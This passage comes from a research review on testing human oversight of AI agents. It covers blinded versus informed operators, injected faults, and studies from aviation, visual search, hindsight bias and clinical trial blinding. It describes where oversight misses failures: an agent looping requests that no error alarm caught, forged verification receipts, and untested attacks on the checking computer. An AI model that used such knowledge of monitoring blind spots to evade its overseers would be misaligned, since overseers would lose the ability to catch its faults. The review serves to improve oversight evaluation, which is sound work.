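Part of Hua's evaluation resembles the refund test, except that software takes the operator's place. The system can check an agent's work on a separate computer, which issues a signed receipt stating the result. To test the receipts, Hua tampered with them, signed them with the wrong key, let them expire, and changed the code after signing. The system rejected every altered receipt and accepted the genuine one. This is sound evidence that the system rejects these particular forgeries, but Hua, who built the system, also chose the forgeries, so the test covers only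 those Hua thought of. Hua points out that no test had an agent try to break into the checking computer. Hua also raises the open question of whether a receipt issued under old rules would still be valid after the rules change, since the listed contents of a receipt do not include the version of the checks.

Hua's comparison of two repairs shows the same limit. A program kept asking users for a clarification they had already given. Hua wrote 73 checks for the program before either repair existed. The original program failed 50 of them, and both repaired versions passed all 73. But one repaired version still displayed "clarification needed" on one page after the user had answered, because none of the checks covered that page in that state. Writing the checks first kept Hua from adjusting them to suit a result, but they could still miss cases that nobody had thought of.

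Hua also used the system's records to classify 18 incidents by where the fault arose, which safeguard should have caught it, and what was changed to fix it. For 10 of the 18, the records did not show which safeguard had failed. People who log repairs tend to write down what broke and how they fixed it, but they have less reason to record who could have noticed the fault earlier, which researchers studying oversight need to know.

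### Teams that watch what they built

One person's expectations affect a team's judgments less than those of someone working alone, but team members can still share a stake and a set of assumptions. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 failures of a platform on which AI agents write, test and repair software. The team that built the platform diagnosed every failure.

As insiders, the team had unusually good evidence for its diagnoses. It held the platform's detailed records, and for most incidents it could undo the repair and watch the failure return. In one case, the team used its diagnosis to predict a number that a failing test would produce in the next run, and the number appeared three times. An outside analyst with only the logs could not have done most of this. The refund engineers had no comparable evidence for their claim to have "diagnosed" a fault.

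The insiders were also sometimes wrong about their own platform, and they withdrew several diagnoses after taking measurements. For example, they had suspected that the platform had no mechanism for retrying failed work, but it had one, which had operated twice during the run they were examining. The withdrawals, which the paper reports, make the remaining diagnoses more credible.

Shaikh and colleagues consider the lack of independence and the observational design their study's main limitations. They compare their study with an earlier analysis, in which researchers independently sampled 198 user-reported failures from five large data systems. Their own collection over-represents failures that somebody found interesting enough to write down, so they warn readers not to infer from it how common each kind is.

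The collection also cannot show how often people miss failures, because it includes a failure only after somebody has noticed it. All 147 incidents were eventually detected, and nobody knows how many others were not. In one incident, an agent that was supposed to verify other agents' work made the same request 54 times in 11 minutes. Every request succeeded, so no alarm that looks for errors could go off, and the loop ended only because a person noticed it and stopped the run. That person caught an unplanned failure without any help from the evaluators, but the record does not show how many similar loops, if any, ran unnoticed until they hit a spending limit.

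*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) studied operators in the conditions closest to ordinary work. It followed eight engineers who took weekly turns on call for an online data service that their own team had developed. An AI agent posted an assessment of each ticket reporting a problem after consulting a runbook, a collection of documents that tell engineers how to diagnose and fix known problems. The engineer on duty then decided what to do. In the second half of the study, the agent also compared its assessment with the eventual solution and suggested improvements to the runbook. The study covered 232 tickets in 17 weeks.

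All the incidents were real, so the engineers were in-house operators with no advance knowledge of the fault, a combination the refund test lacked. But the study provides little evidence about detection. Automatic alarms generated 203 of the tickets and customers the other 29, so the engineers did not have to notice the problems themselves. Every alarm also linked to a page on how to investigate it. On the scale of operator knowledge from 1 to 6, these engineers usually began at level 3 or 4, as they would on any working day.

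The study also does not isolate diagnosis. D'Antonio and Xie measured the time until a ticket was resolved, which depends on many things besides the engineer. They regret not measuring the time until diagnosis, which their ticketing system did not record. Their weekly totals work out at 4.2 days per alarm ticket in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. They report an encouraging fall in resolution time, and the average for alarm tickets did fall from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth, but there was no such fall between the two phases. The figures begin with the agent already in use, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. The study does show that a team can work with such an agent for four months without obvious harm, and that these engineers wanted to keep it.

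Two episodes are more informative about oversight than the averages. In one, the agent proposed adding a runbook step that involved a log file, and the reviewer rejected it because the file did not exist in that context. In the other, an internal software library caused a failure that no runbook covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related page that helped little, and the engineer on call solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing instructions. Knowing the system well probably helped the engineers in both cases.

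### Are in-house operators the representative ones?

As these episodes suggest, the best argument for testing in-house operators is that they will be doing the job at many companies. D'Antonio and Xie explain that their company typically draws its on-call engineers from the development team. Testing outsiders instead would show how well they handle a system they will never have to watch. An outsider might fail only because they did not know which log files exist, and the evaluators would then report a weakness that the company's real oversight does not have.

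The argument is correct about who should take the test, but it does not justify telling them the answer. An engineer responding to a real alarm knows how the service works but not what has broken, and a representative test has to reproduce both conditions. The refund engineers may have known how the service worked, but they also knew what had broken.

Evaluators can apply this by separating the operator's knowledge of the system from the operator's knowledge of the test. An on-call engineer's understanding of the software, its logs and its past failures is part of the job, and removing it would make the test less realistic. The identity and timing of the injected fault, and the answer key, exist only because there is a test, so evaluators should keep them from the operator. Some knowledge falls in between, such as an engineer's long-held suspicion that the refund agent handles policy updates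 badly. The engineer may use that suspicion, as they would on a normal day, but if they suggested an outdated policy as the fault to inject, they should not be an operator in that trial.

In a team of eight, one engineer can help choose the faults and then sit out, which leaves seven operators who know the system but not the faults. The engineer who sits out may be the team's most experienced operator. A person working alone, like Hua, would need someone else to choose the faults and decide when to inject them.

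Evaluators also need to check whether in-house operators are representative of the people who will oversee the system. D'Antonio and Xie warn that their engineers may have had extra knowledge from developing the service, and that anyone repeating the study should take this into account. Even within one team, the engineer on call this week may not have written the part that fails. If the refund company plans to have customer-service supervisors watch its agent, its engineers are the wrong people to test. The same is true if it sells the agent to other businesses, whose employees will oversee a system they did not build.

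### Outside participants who had to find the fault

Of the studies considered here, only the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues hid known faults from people who had no part in building the system and recorded who found them. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, several of whom recalled accepting outputs with little checking and realising it only when something went wrong. They then designed the laboratory study with 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skill as intermediate.

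Each participant completed two rounds of three programming tasks. In every round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible defect for the third. The order varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They could submit a task once it passed a set of basic checks.

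In one task, the agent had to add up what each club member owed after refunds. The silent defect was that its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the problem at once, because the total should have been zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

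| Number of tasks in which the participant | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| then resolved it | 9 | 17 |
| resolved it by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants rarely failed for lack of effort. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than they had to, but in 23 of them the extra effort was generic, such as repeating an existing example or telling the agent to "check" the code. In another five, participants had output in front of them that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

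Participants who recognised a defect fixed it in 26 of 30 cases (87%), while participants overall resolved 28 of 71 (39%). The difference gives a rough idea of how much a test could overstate performance if the researchers told everyone what was wrong with the code. Such a test would measure little more than the ability to repair a known defect, and the score might be nearer 87% than 39%. The comparison is imperfect, because participants who needed to be told about the defect might have had more trouble fixing it.

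In the second round, after feedback and practice, participants made better use of what they found, though they did not check more often. Of those who had evidence of the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. When the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant, but the increase in well-aimed tests was not. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to think that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. That participant had moved from level 1 (ordinary work) to level 2 (work in which somebody plants faults).

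Participants' confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, even though they had seen their own mistakes by then. A company therefore cannot use its reviewers' stated confidence to find out whether they catch failures. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks whose defect they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

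The results depended heavily on the choice of operators and defects. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Previous experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Resolution rates varied even more across the six defects than across skill levels, from 8% in a task about overlapping class times to 75% in the task about refunds, a wider spread than the researchers had expected from their pilot. The overall figure of 39% is an average over these six defects, and a different six could have produced a very different figure.

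### After a visible failure

The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success relaxes them again. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive because the 9% comes from only six people.

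Another reason for caution is that the other participants, who met the silent defect before the visible one in a round, resolved 39% of silent defects. If a visible failure gave people a boost that wore off, the six people's success should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the abilities of those six people or the fact that their silent defect always came last in the round. Overall, silent defects that followed a visible one were not resolved noticeably more often than those that preceded it.

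If the short-lived effect is real, an obvious injected fault would make operators more alert on the next trial, and a test with many faults in an hour would keep them more alert than they are at work. Evaluators could check for this by varying the number of clean trials between faults and seeing whether operators detect fewer faults as the gap grows.

Given the study's other limits, reviewers in practice might catch more defects than its participants did, or fewer. The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects. Professional developers reviewing their own company's code would know it better but have far more of it to read. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have received more attention. The experiment does show that people who do not know which outputs are faulty can check an agent's work, feel confident about it and still miss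 most of the silent defects. None of the studies with in-house operators could have shown this, because none of them hid a known fault from its operators and counted the misses.

### Why a visible defect is not the same as an informed operator

Dissanayake and colleagues' contrast between silent and visible defects does not provide a useful comparison of uninformed and informed operators. Participants were informed of a visible defect by a failed check and an explanatory comment. The paper does not report how many visible defects they resolved, and the figure would mean little, because they had to deal with the failure before they could hand in the task.

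The faults also differed. In the refund task, the silent version gave a plausible total that was wrong for some members, while the visible version returned nothing. Many people would have noticed an empty result even without a failed check. Some of the advantage of visible defects therefore comes from how crude they were, and the study cannot show how much.

The knowledge also came from different sources. The failed check was part of the system, like an alarm that an operator would also see at work, whereas the evaluators gave the refund engineers their information.

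To measure the effect of knowledge alone, researchers would have to give every participant the same silent defect and decide at random whom to tell about it. One group might learn that the code ignores refunds, another only that something is wrong, and a third nothing. Comparing the groups would show the effect of each additional piece of information. Prior involvement is harder to assign at random, but researchers could have half the participants help write the agent's instructions and then ask everyone to review its work. None of the six studies discussed here used either design.

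## Controlled experiments that change what people know or whom they work for

Experiments in aviation, visual search, psychology and law have come closer than the oversight studies to isolating the effects of knowledge and allegiance, because the researchers controlled what participants knew or whom they worked for. But the participants flew simulators, looked for tools among toys and scored offenders' files, so the size of an effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size in someone watching a refund agent.

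### Expecting the failure

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators and usually know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well the rehearsed skills hold up when pilots do not know. Eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots faced an aerodynamic stall (in which the wings lose lift), wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When these emergencies came in the form used in training, every pilot responded correctly, according to a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they had not practised. Some could not recognise what was happening, according to Kinney's (2018) master's thesis reviewing this research, *Physiological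 Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*.

The perfect score on familiar emergencies resembles the refund engineers' 20 out of 20, and it did not predict how the same pilots would do on unfamiliar ones. But the experiment changed two things at once, because the unfamiliar emergencies were unexpected and also looked different. Kinney also objects that the researchers told the pilots they were not assessing personal skill, which may have reduced effort, and that the colleague in the other seat was an accomplice who acted only on request. If these conditions were the same for both kinds of emergency, they cannot easily explain the difference, although a passive colleague probably matters more to a confused pilot.

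Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same and changed only the circumstances around it. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from stalls in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, with half facing the unexpected one first. In the expected version, the pilots knew they would stall on crossing a landmark. In the other, they believed a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just before that stall, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which took their eyes off the instruments.

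The researchers scored each recovery against four criteria taken from the official procedure:

| Criterion | Pilots who met it, stall expected | Pilots who met it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough, and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

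No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when prepared, and 14 of the 20 met fewer. The average time to the first response doubled, from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though Landman and colleagues warn that the sickness question probably affected the timings. Kinney argues that distraction could explain the whole result just as well as surprise could. The pilots called the distraction realistic, and a person who oversees an agent will often be doing something else too, so a company might reasonably want to measure the combined effect. That measurement would not show how much of the effect came from lack of warning.

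In the simulator, the pilots carried out the stall recovery less correctly when the stall came as a surprise, even though the control column shook to warn them and they had practised the recovery shortly before. An informed test may therefore overstate how well operators perform even the two steps it does measure, choosing a response and carrying it out. The invented figures for the chain of four steps leave out this effect, because they assume that informed and uninformed operators do both equally well.

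Most of this would not have shown up in the pilots' own accounts. Their ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their answers about whether they had immediately known how to respond barely differed between the two versions. Every pilot still recovered safely. Many fell short of the criteria even when they expected the stall, which suggests that the short practice session had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues leave open whether thorough training would protect pilots against surprise.

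Kinney describes a similar drop in an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues (2014). On their first attempt, 73% of pilots applied the correct procedure to both kinds of stall they were practising. Later, when a tailwind caused a stall before they expected anything to happen, 22% did. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that fewer than half of the pilots kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. Landman and colleagues point out that Schroeder's team had no control condition, so the drop from 73% to 22% can't be attributed to surprise alone.

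How much of this applies to AI oversight depends on why surprise does harm. Psychologists separate startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening, from surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. An outdated refund policy would not startle an operator at a desk, so if the harm came mainly from startle, the flight experiments would have little bearing on that operator's work. The evidence is mixed. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that stronger startle went with slower information processing in a simulator. Kinney also ran experiments with students and private and commercial pilots. Participants flew worse when engine failures and stalls were unexpected, but those with the strongest bodily reactions did not fly worse than the others. During the unexpected stall, participants'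 eye movements suggested that they had not recognised what was happening. An operator who believes that the agent is working normally could make the same mistake without being startled.

Time pressure transfers less well from aviation to AI oversight. Two seconds matter to a pilot in a stall but not to someone reviewing a refund, who can stop and think. They might also matter to someone watching an agent that can delete a database in one step.

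### How often failures occur

In visual search tests, people look for a target, such as a tool, among other objects and say whether it is there. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) varied how often the target appeared. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of them did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their answer to the previous picture. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds for a tool. All of them knew roughly how common targets would be in the next set of pictures, and the researchers had warned them not to slip into answering "absent" automatically.

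| Pictures with a target | Targets missed, no correction possible | Targets missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

False alarms also became rarer in the group without the key, falling from 0.7% to 0.06% as targets became scarce. These rates fit the signal-detection account, in which rarity changes the criterion but not sensitivity. They give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three frequencies, while the criterion rose by about 0.8 standard deviations between the most and the least common targets. An ideal observer with the same sensitivity would have raised it by about 1.0, whatever the relative importance of misses and false alarms, so the observers made about three quarters of the ideal shift. This is a rough estimate from group averages, since the ten people together made only four to seven false alarms at each frequency.

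Fleck and Mitroff argue instead that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. That would explain why the correction key removed so many misses, and why people without the key slowed down after missing a rare target even though nobody had told them about the mistake. Wolfe's group had found that penalising people for answering too fast did not reduce misses much. Fleck and Mitroff reply that those people may have started searching later instead of searching longer. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their last answer did not eliminate the effect of rarity. Hasty key presses therefore seem to account for many misses in quick, simple searches but not for the effect in general.

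In a more recent account, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, and they also give up sooner. Giving up sooner is a problem for correcting a test's hit rate with the formula for the criterion, because an operator who stops reading an agent's log before the faulty line gets no evidence from that line. If operators read less of each log at work than in a test full of faults, their sensitivity at work is also lower, and the corrected hit rate will be too high.

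The pace of the work seems to matter a great deal. Observers in Fleck and Mitroff's tool search answered in under three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. A large laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found that how often abnormalities appeared had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. A supervisor who clicks through hundreds of permission requests from an agent works more like the observers in the tool search, and a button that reopens the last request might help. A programmer who spends ten minutes on each piece of code is closer to the radiologist, and the case for a large effect of rarity is weaker there.

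One kind of target can also be rare even when targets overall are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which game players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those 30 only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because particular items are harder to see. But if the frequency of each kind matters, a test can contain a realistic number of faults overall and still make one kind far too common.

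Planted faults have the same problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a rare letter T among Ls, and added "probe" trials that contained a known target and ended with feedback. The probes reduced misses. In a second experiment, people searched for two rare targets, T and O, and the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared in the probes. Eye tracking showed that probes drew people's gaze towards the features of the letter they had seen most often. The probes did not lead people to inspect more items or change their criterion.

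This mechanism differs from the one in the signal-detection model, which predicted that planted faults would make operators readier to intervene against faults of any kind. If Becker and colleagues' result holds for oversight, operators at a company that keeps planting outdated policies will become good at spotting outdated policies, but perhaps no better at spotting a customer who has received two refunds. Letters on a screen are very different from refund decisions, though. An experienced operator may group faults by meaning, in which case practice with an old refund policy would also help with an old price list.

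### A fault of a kind nobody mentioned

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small round growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location. When shown the image afterwards, all 24 could see the gorilla.

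The radiologists found far more nodules than a group of untrained people did, and none of the untrained people noticed the gorilla. The radiologists' expertise helped them find what they were looking for but did not guarantee they would notice something else in the same place.

A hint about where to look can help an operator catch more errors, even if the operator judges each detail no better. Suppose a refund decision has 12 details that could be wrong, such as the purchase date, the amount or the customer's identity. The operator has time to check three, and recognises an error 90% of the time when checking the right detail. If the evaluators have said that the agent uses an old return period, the operator checks the purchase date and catches 90% of the faulty decisions. Without that hint, an operator who picks three details at random checks the right one a quarter of the time and catches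 22.5%.

Real operators do not choose at random, and experience should improve their choices. Kinney describes a study by McKinney and Davis (2003) in which experienced pilots rated reports of US Air Force accidents. Among the pilots in those accidents, those with more flying hours had handled the emergency better if they had practised the whole scenario before, but not if it had a new element. The study compared past accidents, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that time on the job is a poor substitute for a test with unfamiliar faults.

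Operators might miss faults in an AI agent's output more or less often than the radiologists missed the gorilla. Nobody had asked the radiologists to report gorillas, and missing one harms no patient, whereas an operator's job is to report anything wrong, so an operator might search more broadly. But few faults in an agent's output are as conspicuous as a gorilla. The percentage is also imprecise, because each radiologist contributed a single yes or no. A result of 20 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 93%. Evaluators can hardly get more data from each person, because anyone who has noticed one gorilla will look for others.

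### Why "it was obvious" is weak evidence

Suppose one of the refund engineers says after the session that the old policy was obvious from the first refund and that anyone would have spotted it. The engineer may be sincere, but Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, showed why such a report is weak evidence that the policy was obvious at the time.

Fischhoff gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome had been in light of the account. Some students read only the account. He also told others which outcome had supposedly occurred, naming a different outcome to each group. Students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding averages were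 21% and 38%.

Only one of the four outcomes can have happened, so most of these students had been told a false one. The effect appeared anyway, so it cannot be explained by the reported outcome being easier to foresee. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant to the students. Likewise, an engineer who knows about the old return period will find the purchase date the most relevant detail on the screen, and may not realise that it was one detail among many.

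In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but they still overestimated how much they would have known. So an evaluator cannot fix a test of informed engineers by asking them to imagine that they were uninformed. In a third experiment, people who knew the outcome also overestimated what others had known without it. Evaluators who choose a fault to inject are in the same position, so they may think the fault is easier to find than it is and be too harsh on an operator who misses it.

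This evidence applies fairly directly to oversight, because judging how clearly a log indicated a fault is much like judging how clearly a text indicated an outcome. Fischhoff's students were not experts and had nothing at stake, so the bias could be larger or smaller in engineers. Blinded operators can also show this bias once they learn the answer. If an operator says in the debriefing that they had suspected the policy all along, the claim is much stronger evidence when they wrote the suspicion down before learning of the fault.

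### Whom the expert works for

The experiments described so far varied what people knew or expected. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) instead varied which side people thought they were working for. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts then scored each offender with two standard instruments for assessing the risk of reoffending.

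Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that, if scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The gap was generally wider on the instrument that requires more personal judgment. These are averages, so some experts may not have been biased. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it cannot show which side moved further from an impartial score.

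Random assignment makes this result useful for thinking about independence. In real trials, prosecution and defence experts may differ because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. In the experiment, the two groups had the same files, instruments and kind of training, so the remaining explanation is the side they believed they were on. In a test with in-house operators, by contrast, the refund engineers differ from outside operators in their loyalty to the company, their knowledge of the software and their knowledge of the injected fault. If they outscore the outsiders, the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

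The forensic experts' task resembles an adjudicator's more than an operator's. They read documents at their own pace and gave a score, as an adjudicator does when deciding whether "the policy looks off" counts as a diagnosis. The experiment is good evidence that professional training and a standard scoring method do not remove the influence of allegiance on adjudicators. It is weaker evidence about how allegiance affects noticing a fault, because the experts knew what they had to assess.

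The direction in which allegiance would affect operators is uncertain. A prosecution expert has an obvious reason to prefer a high score. An engineer who wants the company's oversight to look good has a reason to catch every fault during a test, and may search harder than an outsider would, but in ordinary work the same engineer may be slow to conclude that the agent they built is paying out money by mistake. Allegiance could therefore raise detection in the test and lower it afterwards. Researchers could look for the drop in detection by giving outside operators identical records of an agent's work, without mentioning the fault, and telling a random half that they are reviewing for the developer and the other half that they are reviewing for a customer.

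## Comparisons across trials: unblinded assessors and evaluations run by developers

The experiment with forensic experts showed that allegiance alone can change a professional's scores, but not how much such influences distort real evaluations. Measuring that distortion requires a large collection of evaluations to compare, which medicine has. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared clinical trials that differ in one design feature, such as whether the person who assessed the patients knew who had received the treatment. This kind of research is called meta-epidemiology.

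### How researchers compare trials

Many of these comparisons use a number called the ratio of odds ratios. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients a new wound dressing and another 100 the usual one. Two assessors then judge every wound, but only one of them knows which dressing each patient had. (These figures are invented.)

| | Unhealed, new dressing | Unhealed, usual dressing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
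| Blinded assessor | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded assessor | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.43 |

The odds of failure are the number of unhealed wounds divided by the number of healed ones. For the blinded assessor, they are 40/60 = 0.67 with the new dressing and 50/50 = 1 with the usual one, so the odds ratio is 0.67. An odds ratio below 1 means the new dressing did better. The unblinded assessor's judgments give an odds ratio of 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one, 0.43/0.67 = 0.64. A value below 1 means the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessor, and a value of 1 means blinding made no difference.

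Researchers call a ratio of 0.64 a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio, which is easy to misread. In this example, the blinded assessor finds that failures fall by 10 percentage points and the unblinded assessor finds that they fall by 20. The apparent benefit doubles even though the two assessors disagree about only 10 of the 200 patients.

The dressing example is a comparison within a trial. Both assessors judge the same patients, so differences between patients, hospitals or treatments cannot explain why their results differ. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected trials of this kind in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Even within a trial, the two assessments may differ in more than blinding. The blinded assessor may judge a photograph while the unblinded one examines the patient, or one may be a nurse and the other a doctor. The team checked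 for five such differences and found at least one in every trial, though they did not clearly affect the results.

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so researchers more often compare between trials. They take a meta-analysis, which combines trials of similar treatments for the same problem, and check whether its unblinded trials report larger benefits than its blinded ones. They repeat this for many meta-analyses and average the differences. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies that compared similar groups, 20 of them within meta-analyses and four within trials. It excluded studies that grouped trials more broadly, such as every child-health trial from one year, because those trials would differ in their treatments as well as their blinding.

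Trials in the same meta-analysis can still differ in several ways at once. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found that trials with blinded assessors also had three times the odds of properly hiding the next patient's allocation from whoever enrolled patients, and twice the odds of having complete data. A difference in results between blinded and unblinded trials could therefore come from any of these features, so a comparison within a trial is stronger evidence.

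### What unblinded assessors do to results

Hróbjartsson's team obtained results from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes required personal judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. The treatment looked better to the unblinded assessors in 15 of the 21. The average ratio of odds ratios was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

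In the typical trial, Hróbjartsson and colleagues could remove this bias by changing the unblinded assessor's verdict on 3% of patients. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients. They disagreed about the other 22%, but most of these disagreements cancelled out because they did not consistently favour one group. High agreement between two adjudicators in an oversight test is therefore weak evidence that the result is unbiased if one or both know which result the company wants.

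The unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among control patients and 35% fewer among patients who had the experimental treatment. The leniency common to both groups largely cancels out when they are compared, so the bias comes from the extra leniency towards the experimental group.

Unblinded assessors do not always favour the new treatment. In one trial that compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the older intravenous form, the unblinded assessments strongly favoured the intravenous form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues consider this a probable case of bias against the new treatment, and say that the size and direction of the bias depend on what the assessors are predisposed to see. An adjudicator in an oversight test could likewise be too harsh, for example if they belong to a security team that has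 been warning about the agent for months.

### Why the reviews disagree

Page's team found no average effect of unblinded assessors in four studies that mixed all kinds of outcomes, with a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). This seems to conflict with the other result they report, the 0.64 from Hróbjartsson's team for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. Two further reviews of comparisons within trials found that unblinded assessors also exaggerated the benefit in other subjective outcomes. The exaggeration was 0.23 standard deviations when assessors scored patients on a scale, and the ratio was 0.73 when the outcome was the time until some event.

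These figures are poor evidence that blinding matters for subjective outcomes and not for objective ones, though that may be true. The studies behind the 1.01 made comparisons between trials, while the study behind the 0.64 made them within trials, so the type of comparison could explain the gap as well as the type of outcome. In their 21 trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a stronger bias for the most subjective outcomes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

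MetaBLIND, a later study by Moustgaard and colleagues, helped a little to separate the two explanations. It compared between trials but restricted its main analysis of assessors to subjective outcomes. That analysis covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses and still found no average effect. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective of these outcomes, 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective. If lenient judgments were driving the results, the ratio should have fallen as outcomes became more subjective. It rose instead, but the uncertainty around each figure is wide enough that the rise could be chance.

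*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reports the ROBES study, which drew on 2,443 trials. The study used the risk-of-bias judgments already made for each trial in Cochrane reviews, a widely used series of medical reviews. Trials with a high or unclear risk of bias from poor blinding exaggerated benefits by about 13%. These judgments covered the blinding of patients, staff and assessors together, so the 13% doesn't isolate the effect of unblinded assessors.

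One result in ROBES suggests that lenient assessors were not the only factor. The ratio was 0.83 for deaths from any cause, the same as for subjective outcomes, even though assessors have little room for judgment about whether a patient has died. Unblinded staff may have cared for the two groups differently, or the unblinded trials may have been worse in other ways. After adjustment for other weaknesses in design, the ratio for deaths was 0.87 and no longer statistically distinguishable from 1, while the ratio for subjective outcomes barely changed, at 0.84.

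The most recent of these reviews, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), pooled 47 studies. It rated the certainty of each result using GRADE, which lowers the rating for problems such as confounding and imprecision.

| Source | Comparison | Who was unblinded | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within trials, mostly subjective outcomes | Assessors | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | None given |
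| Page and colleagues | Between trials, all outcomes | Assessors | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) | None given |
| Savović and colleagues | Between trials, all outcomes | Patients, staff or assessors | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | None given |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials, subjective outcomes | Assessors | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | None given |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials | Assessors | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
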